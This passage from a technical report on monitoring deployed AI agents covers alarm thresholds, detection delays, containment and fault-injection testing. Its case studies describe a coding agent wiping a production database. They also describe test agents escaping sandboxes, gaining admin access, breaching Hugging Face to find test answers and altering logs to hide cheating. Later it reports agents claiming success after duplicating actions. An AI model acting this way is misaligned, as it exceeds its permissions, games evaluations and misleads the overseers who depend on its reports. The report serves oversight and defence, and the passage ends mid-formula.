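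$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. With nine misses in 52 cases, the classifier might catch anywhere from 70 to 91 of the 100 harmful actions in the example. The false positive rate is better established, because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 calls. Its interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. Both intervals assume independent cases, and calls from the same session are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

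Uncertainty about a low false positive rate makes estimates of precision very uncertain. Skynet, the graph-based detector, raised five false alarms on 562 normal sessions, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.4 to 2.1 per cent. If one session in 1,000 were bad, Skynet's precision could be anywhere from 4 to 19 per cent.

A detector that catches all $n$ harmful cases in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 harmful cases without a miss. Anthropic explains that its own set is small because, for each case, an agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must capture and label it.

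### Screening, and thresholds set by cost

Putting a fast filter before a slower reviewer keeps the amount of careful review manageable. In the million-action example, auto mode's fast filter would pass about 915,000 actions immediately and send 85,000 to the reasoning stage, which would release all but about 4,000. But the number of missed harmful actions would rise from about seven to 17.

An operator can decide whether that is worthwhile by putting a cost on each kind of error:

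$$\text{expected loss per action} = \pi(1-R)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)F\,C_{\text{false}}.$$

The best threshold minimises expected loss. Gao gives an equivalent formula in terms of benefits, which also subtracts the cost of running the monitor.

Suppose each false alarm costs £3 of staff time. Using the fast filter alone would add about 81,000 false alarms, costing £243,000, and prevent about ten misses. That is worthwhile only if a missed action costs more than about £23,000 on average. If a false alarm instead causes an automatic block, and retrying costs a penny, the figure falls to £78. A threshold that suits automatic blocking can therefore be far too sensitive when staff have to review each alert.

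Costs also differ between actions. If $q$ is the probability that a particular action is harmful, the operator should flag it when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a review still costs £3, the online shop should check a £60 refund when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 4.8 per cent, and a £6,000 refund when the chance exceeds 0.05 per cent.

A language model may be unable to make such fine distinctions. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email in a collection was phishing, it gave only 11 different answers, and the lowest above zero was 5 per cent. GPT-4o gave only ten, and neither model's set of answers can represent a risk of one in 2,000.

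Operators can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. For example, an operator might act only on the second flag in a session. If false flags are independent, this cuts the share of harmless 200-action sessions with an intervention from 55 to 19 per cent. But it does not prevent harm done in a single action, such as the £6,000 refund.

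### Thresholds that limit false alarms

An operator who can't put a price on errors may still know how many false alarms the staff can handle. Conformal methods turn that number into a threshold, using a calibration set of sessions that the operator knows to be acceptable. If $n$ such sessions have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a new session with score $s$ gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \ge s}{n+1}.$$

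Suppose the operator has a calibration set of 999 acceptable sessions, and four of them score at least as high as a new session. The new session's p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the operator flags every session with a p-value of 1 per cent or less, the expected share of acceptable sessions flagged is at most 1 per cent, however good or bad the detector is. This guarantee requires new acceptable sessions to be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely.

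In the email test, Bista and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. With Claude's scores, an ordinary threshold tuned on a validation set gave 4.0 per cent, while the conformal threshold gave 0.8 per cent but reduced recall from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. GPT-4o's recall fell from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent, because the model gave so few distinct scores that the next stricter threshold excluded a large block of emails. They also proposed using several thresholds. An email with a p-value above 10 per cent passes, emails with lower values go to an analyst and then to a specialist, and software blocks an email only at 0.5 per cent or below.

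*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents. After each step, a small network estimates the risk that the agent's run will fail. The researchers took the highest risk score from each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of those scores would exceed it. Because they used each run's highest score, the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

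On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the monitor raised an alarm on 10.8 to 13.1 per cent of successful runs, depending on how far ahead the network predicted. These rates are slightly above the target, which can happen because the guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets. The monitor caught at least 86 per cent of failures on τ²-Bench, but only 51 to 66 per cent on WebArena, a test of web browsing.

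A simpler statistical detector in the same study caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average its alarms came when only 4 to 8 per cent of the run was left.

Gao found a much larger gap between target and result on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hostile text can redirect an agent. The monitors used activations from the agent's model, in one case together with the visible text, and Gao set their thresholds to keep false alarms below 10 per cent. The actual rates were 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. Gao calculated that if the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7 per cent would have been less than 0.2 per cent. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 successful attacks when Gao set its threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

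The two studies may differ because every task in the τ²-Bench data appeared in both the calibration and test sets, while Gao used different tasks for each. An operator whose customers keep making new kinds of request is closer to Gao's situation.

A false-alarm guarantee also does not ensure that the detector will catch many bad sessions. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that help with machine maintenance, points out that a weak predictor detects less but does not raise the expected rate of false alarms above the chosen limit. A detector that flagged 1 per cent of sessions at random would meet a 1 per cent limit but catch only 1 per cent of the bad ones.

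Strict limits need a lot of data. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 1 per cent needs at least 99 acceptable sessions. For 95 per cent confidence that the chosen threshold keeps false alarms below a limit $\alpha$, Gao's formula requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent cases. That is 59 for a limit of 5 per cent and 748 for 0.4 per cent. A limit of one in 60,000, about the ratio of alerts to prompts in Salesforce's pilot, would take roughly 180,000. A large platform could collect that many in days, though confirming that they were all acceptable would be much harder.

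### Checking after every step

Some tests allow a monitor to check a session as often as it likes. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, start with scores that a second model gives to each step an agent takes. They then compute how much more common the scores so far are in failing sessions than in successful ones:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

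The ratio starts at 1. If each of three odd steps is three times as common in failing sessions as in successful ones, given the steps before it, the ratio rises to 3, then 9, then 27. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of successful sessions, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which happens here at the third step.

This works because the ratio's average over successful sessions stays at 1, even if the monitor stops each session as soon as the ratio reaches 20. If more than one in 20 successful sessions reached that ratio, those sessions alone would push the average above 1. The one-in-20 limit therefore holds however long a session lasts and however often the monitor checks it.

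The proof requires the exact ratio, which nobody knows in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues estimated it from a few hundred labelled sessions. A variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule then exceeded its false-alarm limit on some datasets, so they set the threshold from the highest ratios in a separate set of successful sessions, much as Huang and colleagues later did with risk scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed false alarms on up to 40 per cent of successful sessions, a limit few operators would accept. Their method caught 78 per cent of the failures, with false alarms on 31 per cent of successful sessions. A calibrated threshold on the original scores caught 36 per cent, with false alarms on 12 per cent.

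It isn't clear that E-valuator's extra complexity is worthwhile. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a single calibrated threshold on mathematical problems and harmful conversations. The threshold caught a similar share of bad outputs overall, and caught them earlier. On the mathematical problems, it raised its alarms about halfway through. But each monitor's average delay included only the failures it caught, so a monitor that also caught harder, later failures would look slower. The version of E-valuator that relies on the exact ratio exceeded its limit for one model at targets of 5 and 10 per cent.

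The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. At a false-alarm limit of about 30 per cent, monitors caught over 90 per cent of wrong answers when they used a dedicated checking model, and about half when they used the answering model's own confidence, which requires no extra model.

The same mathematics can help people who test an agent by hand. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses it to let auditors choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time, while still controlling false alarms.

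### Counting harm that nobody noticed

Setting a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed harmful actions requires the base rate, but an operator can count only the harmful actions that were flagged. Suppose staff review every flag in the million-action example and confirm 83 harmful actions. The total number of harmful actions is 83 divided by the recall, so the confirmed cases are consistent with a total of 100 at Anthropic's recall of 83 per cent, or 437 at the 19 per cent that Ji and colleagues measured on their harder requests.

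Test sets also leave out harm that nobody noticed, so the operator will probably overestimate recall and therefore underestimate the base rate.

Reading a random sample of unflagged actions avoids this bias but takes a lot of work. If 17 of the 996,000 unflagged actions are misses, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those actions has less than a 2 per cent chance of finding any. Finding no misses in a sample of that size is also compatible with there being nearly 3,000 in the million actions. Reading more of the actions that scored just below the threshold may turn up misses faster, but will not find harmful actions that the detector scored as entirely safe.

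An independent source of reports can help estimate how many harmful actions the detector misses. If customers' complaints reveal 20 harmful actions and the detector had flagged ten of them, its recall is about 50 per cent, and the 83 confirmed cases suggest a total of about 166. That total is too low if customers tend to notice the same obvious cases as the detector. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal some errors, such as extra refunds, because the customers who receive them have little reason to complain.

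Unnoticed harm also gets into the calibration data. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of τ²-Bench's shop agent against five rules for using its tools and found violations in 21. Their monitor treats successful runs as examples of acceptable behaviour. If runs like these have high risk scores, they raise the threshold, and the monitor then misses more runs of the same kind.

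## From alarm to intervention, and how late the alarms of 2026 came

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or a program acts on it while there is still time to stop or undo the damage. Let $D$ be the detection delay, $T$ the time the operator then takes to respond, and $W$ the time between the bad action and the point at which nobody can reverse it. The alarm can prevent the whole loss only if

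$$D + T < W.$$

If the online shop can cancel a refund for two hours after the agent issues it, $W$ is two hours. For an email, $W$ is zero, so only a check before sending can help. Some harm has no single deadline. If an agent copies customer records all night, an alarm at 2 a.m. still saves the records it has not yet copied.

Recall figures usually include flags that come too late to act on. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of wrong refunds, but staff see only a third of those flags in the two hours before the money leaves. The shop can then cancel 30 per cent of its wrong refunds. It could cancel more with a detector that flags only half of them but does so in time.

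### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

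A monitor that raised the alarm a minute after the request would have been 51 seconds late. An action classifier could have intervened in time, but it might not have recognised the danger. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command. It is plainly a deletion, but it identifies the target by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer would have had to look up whether this was the live database or a disposable copy.

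The same account shows that $W$ depended on how the request arrived. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data if a person deleted a database through its website, but deleted the data at once if software sent the request directly. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request. With that delay, even Salesforce's pilot, which processes sessions 12 to 24 hours late, could have raised the alarm in time. Making the action reversible probably did more for Railway's customers than a faster detector would have.

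Early reports overstated the permanent loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described months of lost data and a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware later reported that PocketOS had recovered its data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate off-site copies. Railway has an interest in this account, but the recovery supports it. The outage still happened, and an alarm raised after the deletion could not have prevented all of it.

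### Seven responses, from weakest to strongest

An operator who responds more forcefully to an alarm stops more harm, but also causes more disruption if the alarm is false.

| Response | How fast it must act | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Before the records expire | Storage and a little of an investigator's time |
| Warn the agent or user | Before the agent's next step | A distraction, and warnings that people learn to ignore |
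| Ask a person | Before the action runs | Minutes of staff time while the agent waits |
| Block one action | Before the action runs | Usually one retry |
| Pause the session | Before the next harmful action | A delayed task and perhaps a waiting customer |
| Roll back | Before the saved state disappears | Any good work done since that state |
| Revoke credentials | Before the agent uses them again | An interruption to every session that shares them |

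Logging and warning let the agent continue. They suit weak evidence, such as a support agent's first use of a translation tool, or harm that becomes visible only over many sessions.

Asking a person to approve an action works only if someone is awake and paying attention, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If the action goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, the request offers no protection at night, but if the agent waits indefinitely, a false alarm at midnight can delay a harmless task until morning.

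Blocking stops a particular action but leaves the agent working on the same task, so it may try another way. Blocking is therefore useful when the agent has chosen a careless command, but much less so when it keeps pursuing something it should not have.

A pause prevents further attempts, but it can interrupt a task partway. If the refund agent has cancelled a customer's order but not yet created the replacement, a pause leaves the customer with neither order. The operator can avoid this by grouping such steps, so that the software completes both or neither before it pauses.

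Rolling back means restoring the state from before the bad action. It works well for files and databases with saved versions. It can't take back an email that a customer has already read, and recovering a payment usually requires the recipient's bank to cooperate. A rollback can also erase legitimate changes, such as orders other customers placed in the meantime.

Revoking credentials cuts off the agent's access to tools and data. This is the appropriate response when the agent might act again through another session, but the shop's refund sessions all share one set of credentials, so revoking them on a false alarm would stop refunds for everyone. Suppose that would cost £500, wrongly pausing a session would cost £3, and the suspected action could lose £6,000. If either response would prevent the loss, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 0.05 per cent, and revocation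 when it is above $500/6500$, or about 7.7 per cent. An alarm that is right 2 per cent of the time would therefore justify a pause but not revocation. During the pause, a person could gather the evidence needed to justify revocation.

### Isolating an agent without destroying the evidence

For severe alarms, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends isolating the agent automatically within minutes, because a manual process can leave it running for hours. The sequence has three steps:

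1. Software copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage.
2. It attaches a rule to the agent's identity that denies every request. The identity itself remains, so that investigators can examine its permissions.
3. It notifies the systems that depend on the agent, and these switch to a safe alternative. The shop could send refund requests to its staff.

Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, since someone could restart it with the same identity and permissions. AWS also advises operators to require several people to approve the agent's return and to rehearse the whole procedure every quarter.

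Copying the state comes first because isolation may destroy it and because investigators shouldn't have to rely on the agent's own logs. In the technical report on its July incident, OpenAI describes agents that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader, though none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors receive.

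But copying the agent's state takes time, and AWS gives no measurements of how much. If it takes two minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds can act 12 more times before it loses access. An operator who fears an irreversible action could pause the agent first, then copy its state and revoke its credentials.

### Deciding how much monitoring an agent needs

Few operators can afford every safeguard for every agent. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. Operators can use its three factors (the stakes, how reversible the agent's actions are, and how much freedom the agent has) to decide where to focus safeguards.

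An agent that schedules meetings has low stakes, and it has little freedom if it follows a fixed workflow, so a log and an occasional manual check may be enough. The refund agent handles personal data and moves money, so the shop would want a check before each payment and a monitor that adds up payments across the session. A coding agent that can change live systems, choose its own tools and remember earlier sessions scores high on all three factors. Partnership on AI recommends controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because each catches different failures.

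It lists work in a "sandboxed or test environment" as reversible, but such work may not be. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, but it had an access token that covered the company's whole account, including the live database. An operator should rate an agent by everything it can reach through its credentials and network connections, whatever the environment is called.

### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

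The best-documented detection delays of 2026 also began in a test environment. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep their actions away from other systems. Between 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test questions.

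OpenAI was testing these agents without the safeguards it gives customers, to measure the models' full abilities, and most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. The test also encouraged extreme persistence. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The case therefore can't show how often a customer's agent would do anything similar, but it is more useful as evidence about alarms and responses, because OpenAI relied on security tools and on-call staff, as many companies do.

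The agents crossed several boundaries before and after they reached Hugging Face, and the delays varied widely:

| What the agents did | Date | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet without permission | 26 May | An OpenAI team that observed the activity | Little or none |
| Gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after the service crashed | 9 days |
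| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, from a combination of security signals | At most 58 hours |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI, from credentials it found while investigating another alert | 9 days |
| Regained administrator access at OpenAI | 13 July | OpenAI's security tool, from unusual use of identities | 6 days |

OpenAI had at least two good opportunities to prevent the intrusion. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced this to the test and found that agents were leaving each other messages through a shared software service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

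The second opportunity came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed that service. Responders now found that someone other than the staff had administrator access. They took the service offline, replaced it, removed the exposed credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

This response blocked actions, closing particular routes, but left the same models working on the same tasks, some of which may have been impossible. The intrusion came from those tests, so pausing them until somebody understood why the agents were looking for a way out would probably have prevented it. OpenAI did block the tests entirely on 20 July.

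Part of the problem was that the relevant knowledge was spread across different people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen both the agents' messages to one another and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July crash did not recognise the significance of the messages. A more sensitive detector alone might have changed little, because people had seen the behaviour in May and a detector had raised the alarm in June.

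Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That criticism is easier to make with hindsight. The agents were assigned to attack software, so their suspicious network activity could have looked like ordinary test behaviour. Judging the 27 June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, and resuming within two days is harder to defend.

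### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security telemetry to separate real threats from noise, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

A later, more detailed timeline from Hugging Face is less favourable to its monitoring. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security layers produced signals during the attack, but the system did not connect them or raise their severity in time. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. OpenAI dates the first theft of secrets to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, which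 gives the upper limit of 58 hours.

The timeline attributes 7,677 actions to the agents on Saturday 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to get serious signals to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may well have contributed to the delay. Its investigation confirmed access to five datasets of test answers but found no harm to customers' or partners' data.

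Working out what had happened caused a separate delay. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which language models helped it analyse in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the log was full of attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an incident.

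The analysis also affected containment. According to noze's summary, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. If staff revoke only the credentials that such a search finds, the attacker may keep the rest.

### From recognition to disclosure

Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were involved.

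On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool reported an unusual pattern of requests by internal identities. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. The agents could keep working in the meantime, so the fast alarm was of limited use. They read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

The alert contained no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. Responders made the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of these as credentials it had already replaced, and OpenAI's systems also appeared in its evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The public announcement came five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, according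 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI identify its own agents' conduct. An intrusion at a company with weaker monitoring might have taken much longer to trace. Operators therefore have reason to keep records that link outgoing traffic to a particular agent and run, so they can answer outside complaints quickly.

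Even after the companies had made the connection, a complete shutdown took time. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was off, but they later found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. In the formula at the start of this section, $T$ runs until the last copy stops, so an operator who doesn't know where all its agents are running can't be sure when $T$ ends.

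### A 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

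The new rule makes a pause the default when staff are uncertain, whereas in June the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. This should prevent some harm, but it also means that a false alarm interrupts research whenever staff can't resolve it within half an hour. If that happens often, staff may become too ready to declare alarms false.

An hour is also long enough for the agents to take about 320 actions at their average pace of 11 July. The rule could still have helped against an attack that lasted for days, but a deletion like PocketOS's would be over before the first notification. Such actions need a check before they run, or a delay that makes them reversible.

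OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both claims are plausible, but they concern an incident that OpenAI already understood, and it had improved its retrospective monitoring to find this kind of behaviour. Neither claim shows how many harmless runs the same systems would interrupt. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

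OpenAI is the main source for the dates and decisions inside the company. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was more independent but small, with three people working at OpenAI over a total of six days. It covered how the agents behaved, so it is a limited check on OpenAI's account of its own response.

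Known incidents also make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet. If half of the harmful acts committed in July are discovered within two weeks and the other half after a year, a count made that October will include only the first half, and every delay in it will be two weeks or less. The nine days that OpenAI took to recognise its agents' intrusion may therefore be short compared with the delays for incidents that are still undiscovered.

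## Simulated environments and injected faults

An operator can run the agent in a simulation and deliberately cause faults there, which can expose some harmful behaviour before it reaches any customer. This helps most with rare events. Suppose the online shop's payment service loses its reply after one refund in 10,000. A shop that issues 1,000 refunds a day would meet this fault about every ten days, and its staff might never connect it with a customer who received £60 too much. A tester can cause it in every run. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes the same case for injecting faults into messages between agents, because many of these faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

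### The parts of a simulation

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines a test task as a written instruction, a starting state, a set of tools, and a function that compares the final state with the starting one. A stress test of a customer-service agent also needs a simulated user and a disturbance.

For the refund agent, the starting state is an order for £60 headphones, delivered nine days ago and not refunded. The tools are stand-ins for the order database, the policy page and the payment service. Their credentials must work only inside the simulation, because a test token that also opens live systems can lead to the same outcome as at PocketOS. The disturbance is whatever the tester changes to make the run harder. The run passes the check if the payment records show one £60 refund to the card used for the order.

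The simulated user, which can be a fixed script or a language model, writes the customer's messages. A script is the same in every run but can't answer questions its author didn't foresee. A language model can answer them, but its writing style may affect the result, as Naagarajan and Streif found.

Checking the final state is much safer than trusting the agent's own report. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as charging customers and publishing posts, and kept a ledger of every action that took effect. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

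The check can also be wrong. Lia and Dipta (2026) confirmed in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* that an agent that did nothing would fail all 3,678 of their test variants. Li's check also looks for damage to unrelated records, so it would catch an agent that refunds the right customer and then someone else.

### Real software or an imitation

The most faithful simulation runs real software in a sandbox, such as a copy of the order database and the payment provider's test service. The agent then gets real error messages and is subject to real rules, including whether the provider refuses a second refund on the same order. But someone has to install each tool, reset it after every run and keep it up to date. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports connecting 25 of the 28 tool servers attempted and completing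 1,350 runs in about 58 hours of agent time, or 2.6 minutes each.

A language model can instead simulate the tools, as in the risk-testing system ToolEmu. It uses a tool's description to generate a plausible response to each call. This needs almost no setup, and the tester can try out a tool that doesn't exist yet. However, every tool call then needs an extra model call, which costs money and is usually slower than a database query. The larger problem is that the responses may be inaccurate. The model may make up an order or leave out a refund it has already granted, so it is a poor choice for a test that depends on counting refunds.

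Simulating tools with ordinary code is a compromise. Gupta's simulated tools are short programs that read and change a shared record, and all 1,280 runs together cost around 10 dollars. Li's environment, LIMBO, imitates six services this way and has a virtual clock, so tests can skip a two-hour delay instantly. Such tools are fast and keep exact records, but they are only as realistic as their author's assumptions. If the author assumes that the payment service rejects duplicate refunds and the real one doesn't, an agent that issues them can pass the test and then overpay real customers.

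For tools that move money, the shop should probably use real software or carefully written code, and keep tools imitated by a model for a first look at many unusual situations. It could check this choice by running the same 50 tasks in both kinds of environment and comparing where the agent fails.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

A fault injector usually sits between the agent and its tools. Iannillo and colleagues built one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For each call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments, draws a random number to choose a fault, then alters, delays or withholds the response and logs what it did. Neither the agent nor the tool needs any changes. The tester can fix the random numbers in advance, so two agents that make the same calls get the same faults.

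| Fault | In the refund test | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The payment service doesn't answer | Check for a refund before trying again |
| Partial result | The look-up returns two of the order's three items | Fetch the rest before working out the sum |
| Stale data | The order page still shows no refund, minutes after one | Check the payment record |
| Changed format | Prices now arrive in pence, so £60 appears as 6000 | Confirm the unit before paying |
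| Contradictory instruction | A courier's note asks for the money on another card | Refund the card that paid |
| Failed second agent | The agent that approves refunds stops halfway | Hold the refund and alert staff |

The right response also depends on how long a fault lasts. Retrying makes sense if a tool fails once, but is useless if the tool stays broken.

To choose a realistic mixture of faults, Iannillo and colleagues had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of 1,774 MCP tool servers. About 71 per cent of the faults they injected were plain error messages, 19 per cent were wrong or malformed data, and 10 per cent were delayed or missing responses. Over 91 per cent were permanent. Developers are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce, so brief faults are probably more common in real use than in this mixture.

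The researchers gave 25 tasks to agents built on two open models and three software frameworks. Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88 to 97 per cent of their runs, so an operator who only counted finished runs would have noticed little.

This fall probably overstates how badly the agents handled faults. A permanently broken tool can make a task impossible, and an agent that honestly reports this may still get a low score for completion. Some high scores were misleading too. One agent did every unit conversion from memory, without evidence from its tools, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A refund agent that recites the policy from memory when the policy page fails would look equally good, but its answers would be out of date once the policy changed.

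The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence about model size in general, because the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest advantage for the larger model, and both models come from the same family.

Wrong data may be harder to handle than an error message, because the agent gets no sign of a problem. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed on average 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests for each kind of tool error, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of bad data. Partial data is also a realistic fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, traced many failures to working tools that offered only part of the underlying records, for example because of missing fields or limits on the number of results.

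Gupta tested agents on only 20 tasks, using models from 2024, and concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too fast, do the most damage. But agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. With one model, success fell from 155 of 160 runs to 141 when Gupta paraphrased the task, added irrelevant details or corrected it midway.

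In Lia and Dipta's tests, contradictory instructions lowered agents' pass rates more than tool errors did. In one task, a user asks the agent to set a particular password, and an email from one of the user's contacts tells the agent to use a different one. Across 16 models, the average pass rate was 69.5 per cent on the undisturbed tasks. It fell to 56.6 per cent when an action returned an unclear error, and to 37.7 per cent when somebody other than the user asked for a change. It was 31.3 per cent when both of these were combined with hostile text and a request to act in an unrelated app.

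The size of the effect depends on how the researchers planted these messages. In 195 of their 206 scenarios, they added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, and some agents may have taken this as permission to act on them. The undisturbed tasks included the same sentence, so that sentence can't explain the fall by itself. The result is still a good reason to test the refund agent with notes from couriers, relatives and colleagues, who need not be attackers.

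### A refund without a reply

Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service for a £60 refund. The service sends the money, but the simulation withholds the service's reply and returns a timeout. If the agent tries again without checking, the customer gets £120. If it first checks for an existing refund, it finds one, tells the customer and passes the test.

An agent that never retries would also pass this test, although it would fail customers whose refunds had not gone through. The tester therefore needs a second version, in which the request is lost before the service acts on it. Both versions must return the same timeout message, so that the agent can tell them apart only by checking whether the refund went through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists the three things software can do if the outcome stays unknown: send the request again, treat it as done, or undo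 it. Sending it again is wrong in the first version, as is treating it as done in the second.

LIMBO contains pairs like this, along with two harder faults. In one, the request is still on its way when the timeout appears, and takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the other, the network delivers a request twice and the agent sees only a normal success message. Li measured how often six leading models duplicated an action:

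| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect, but the server reported a fault | Server error | 8% |
| The action took effect late | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The models did well on the simple version because they usually checked before retrying. Agents also completed 99 per cent of the tasks in which the request had never taken effect, so they were not simply reluctant to retry. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 per cent of runs with a lost reply. LIMBO's own refund tool cannot refund twice, so these figures come from other actions, such as sending emails and starting software releases. The instructions also asked for each action to be performed exactly once, and weaker models did markedly worse without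 that instruction.

Checking cannot solve the late case. Suppose an agent always completes the task within a time $T$ of the timeout if the request was lost. It must then send the request again within $T$. Let $\lambda$ be the delay before a completed action appears in the records. If the original request is merely slow and takes effect after more than

$$T + \lambda,$$

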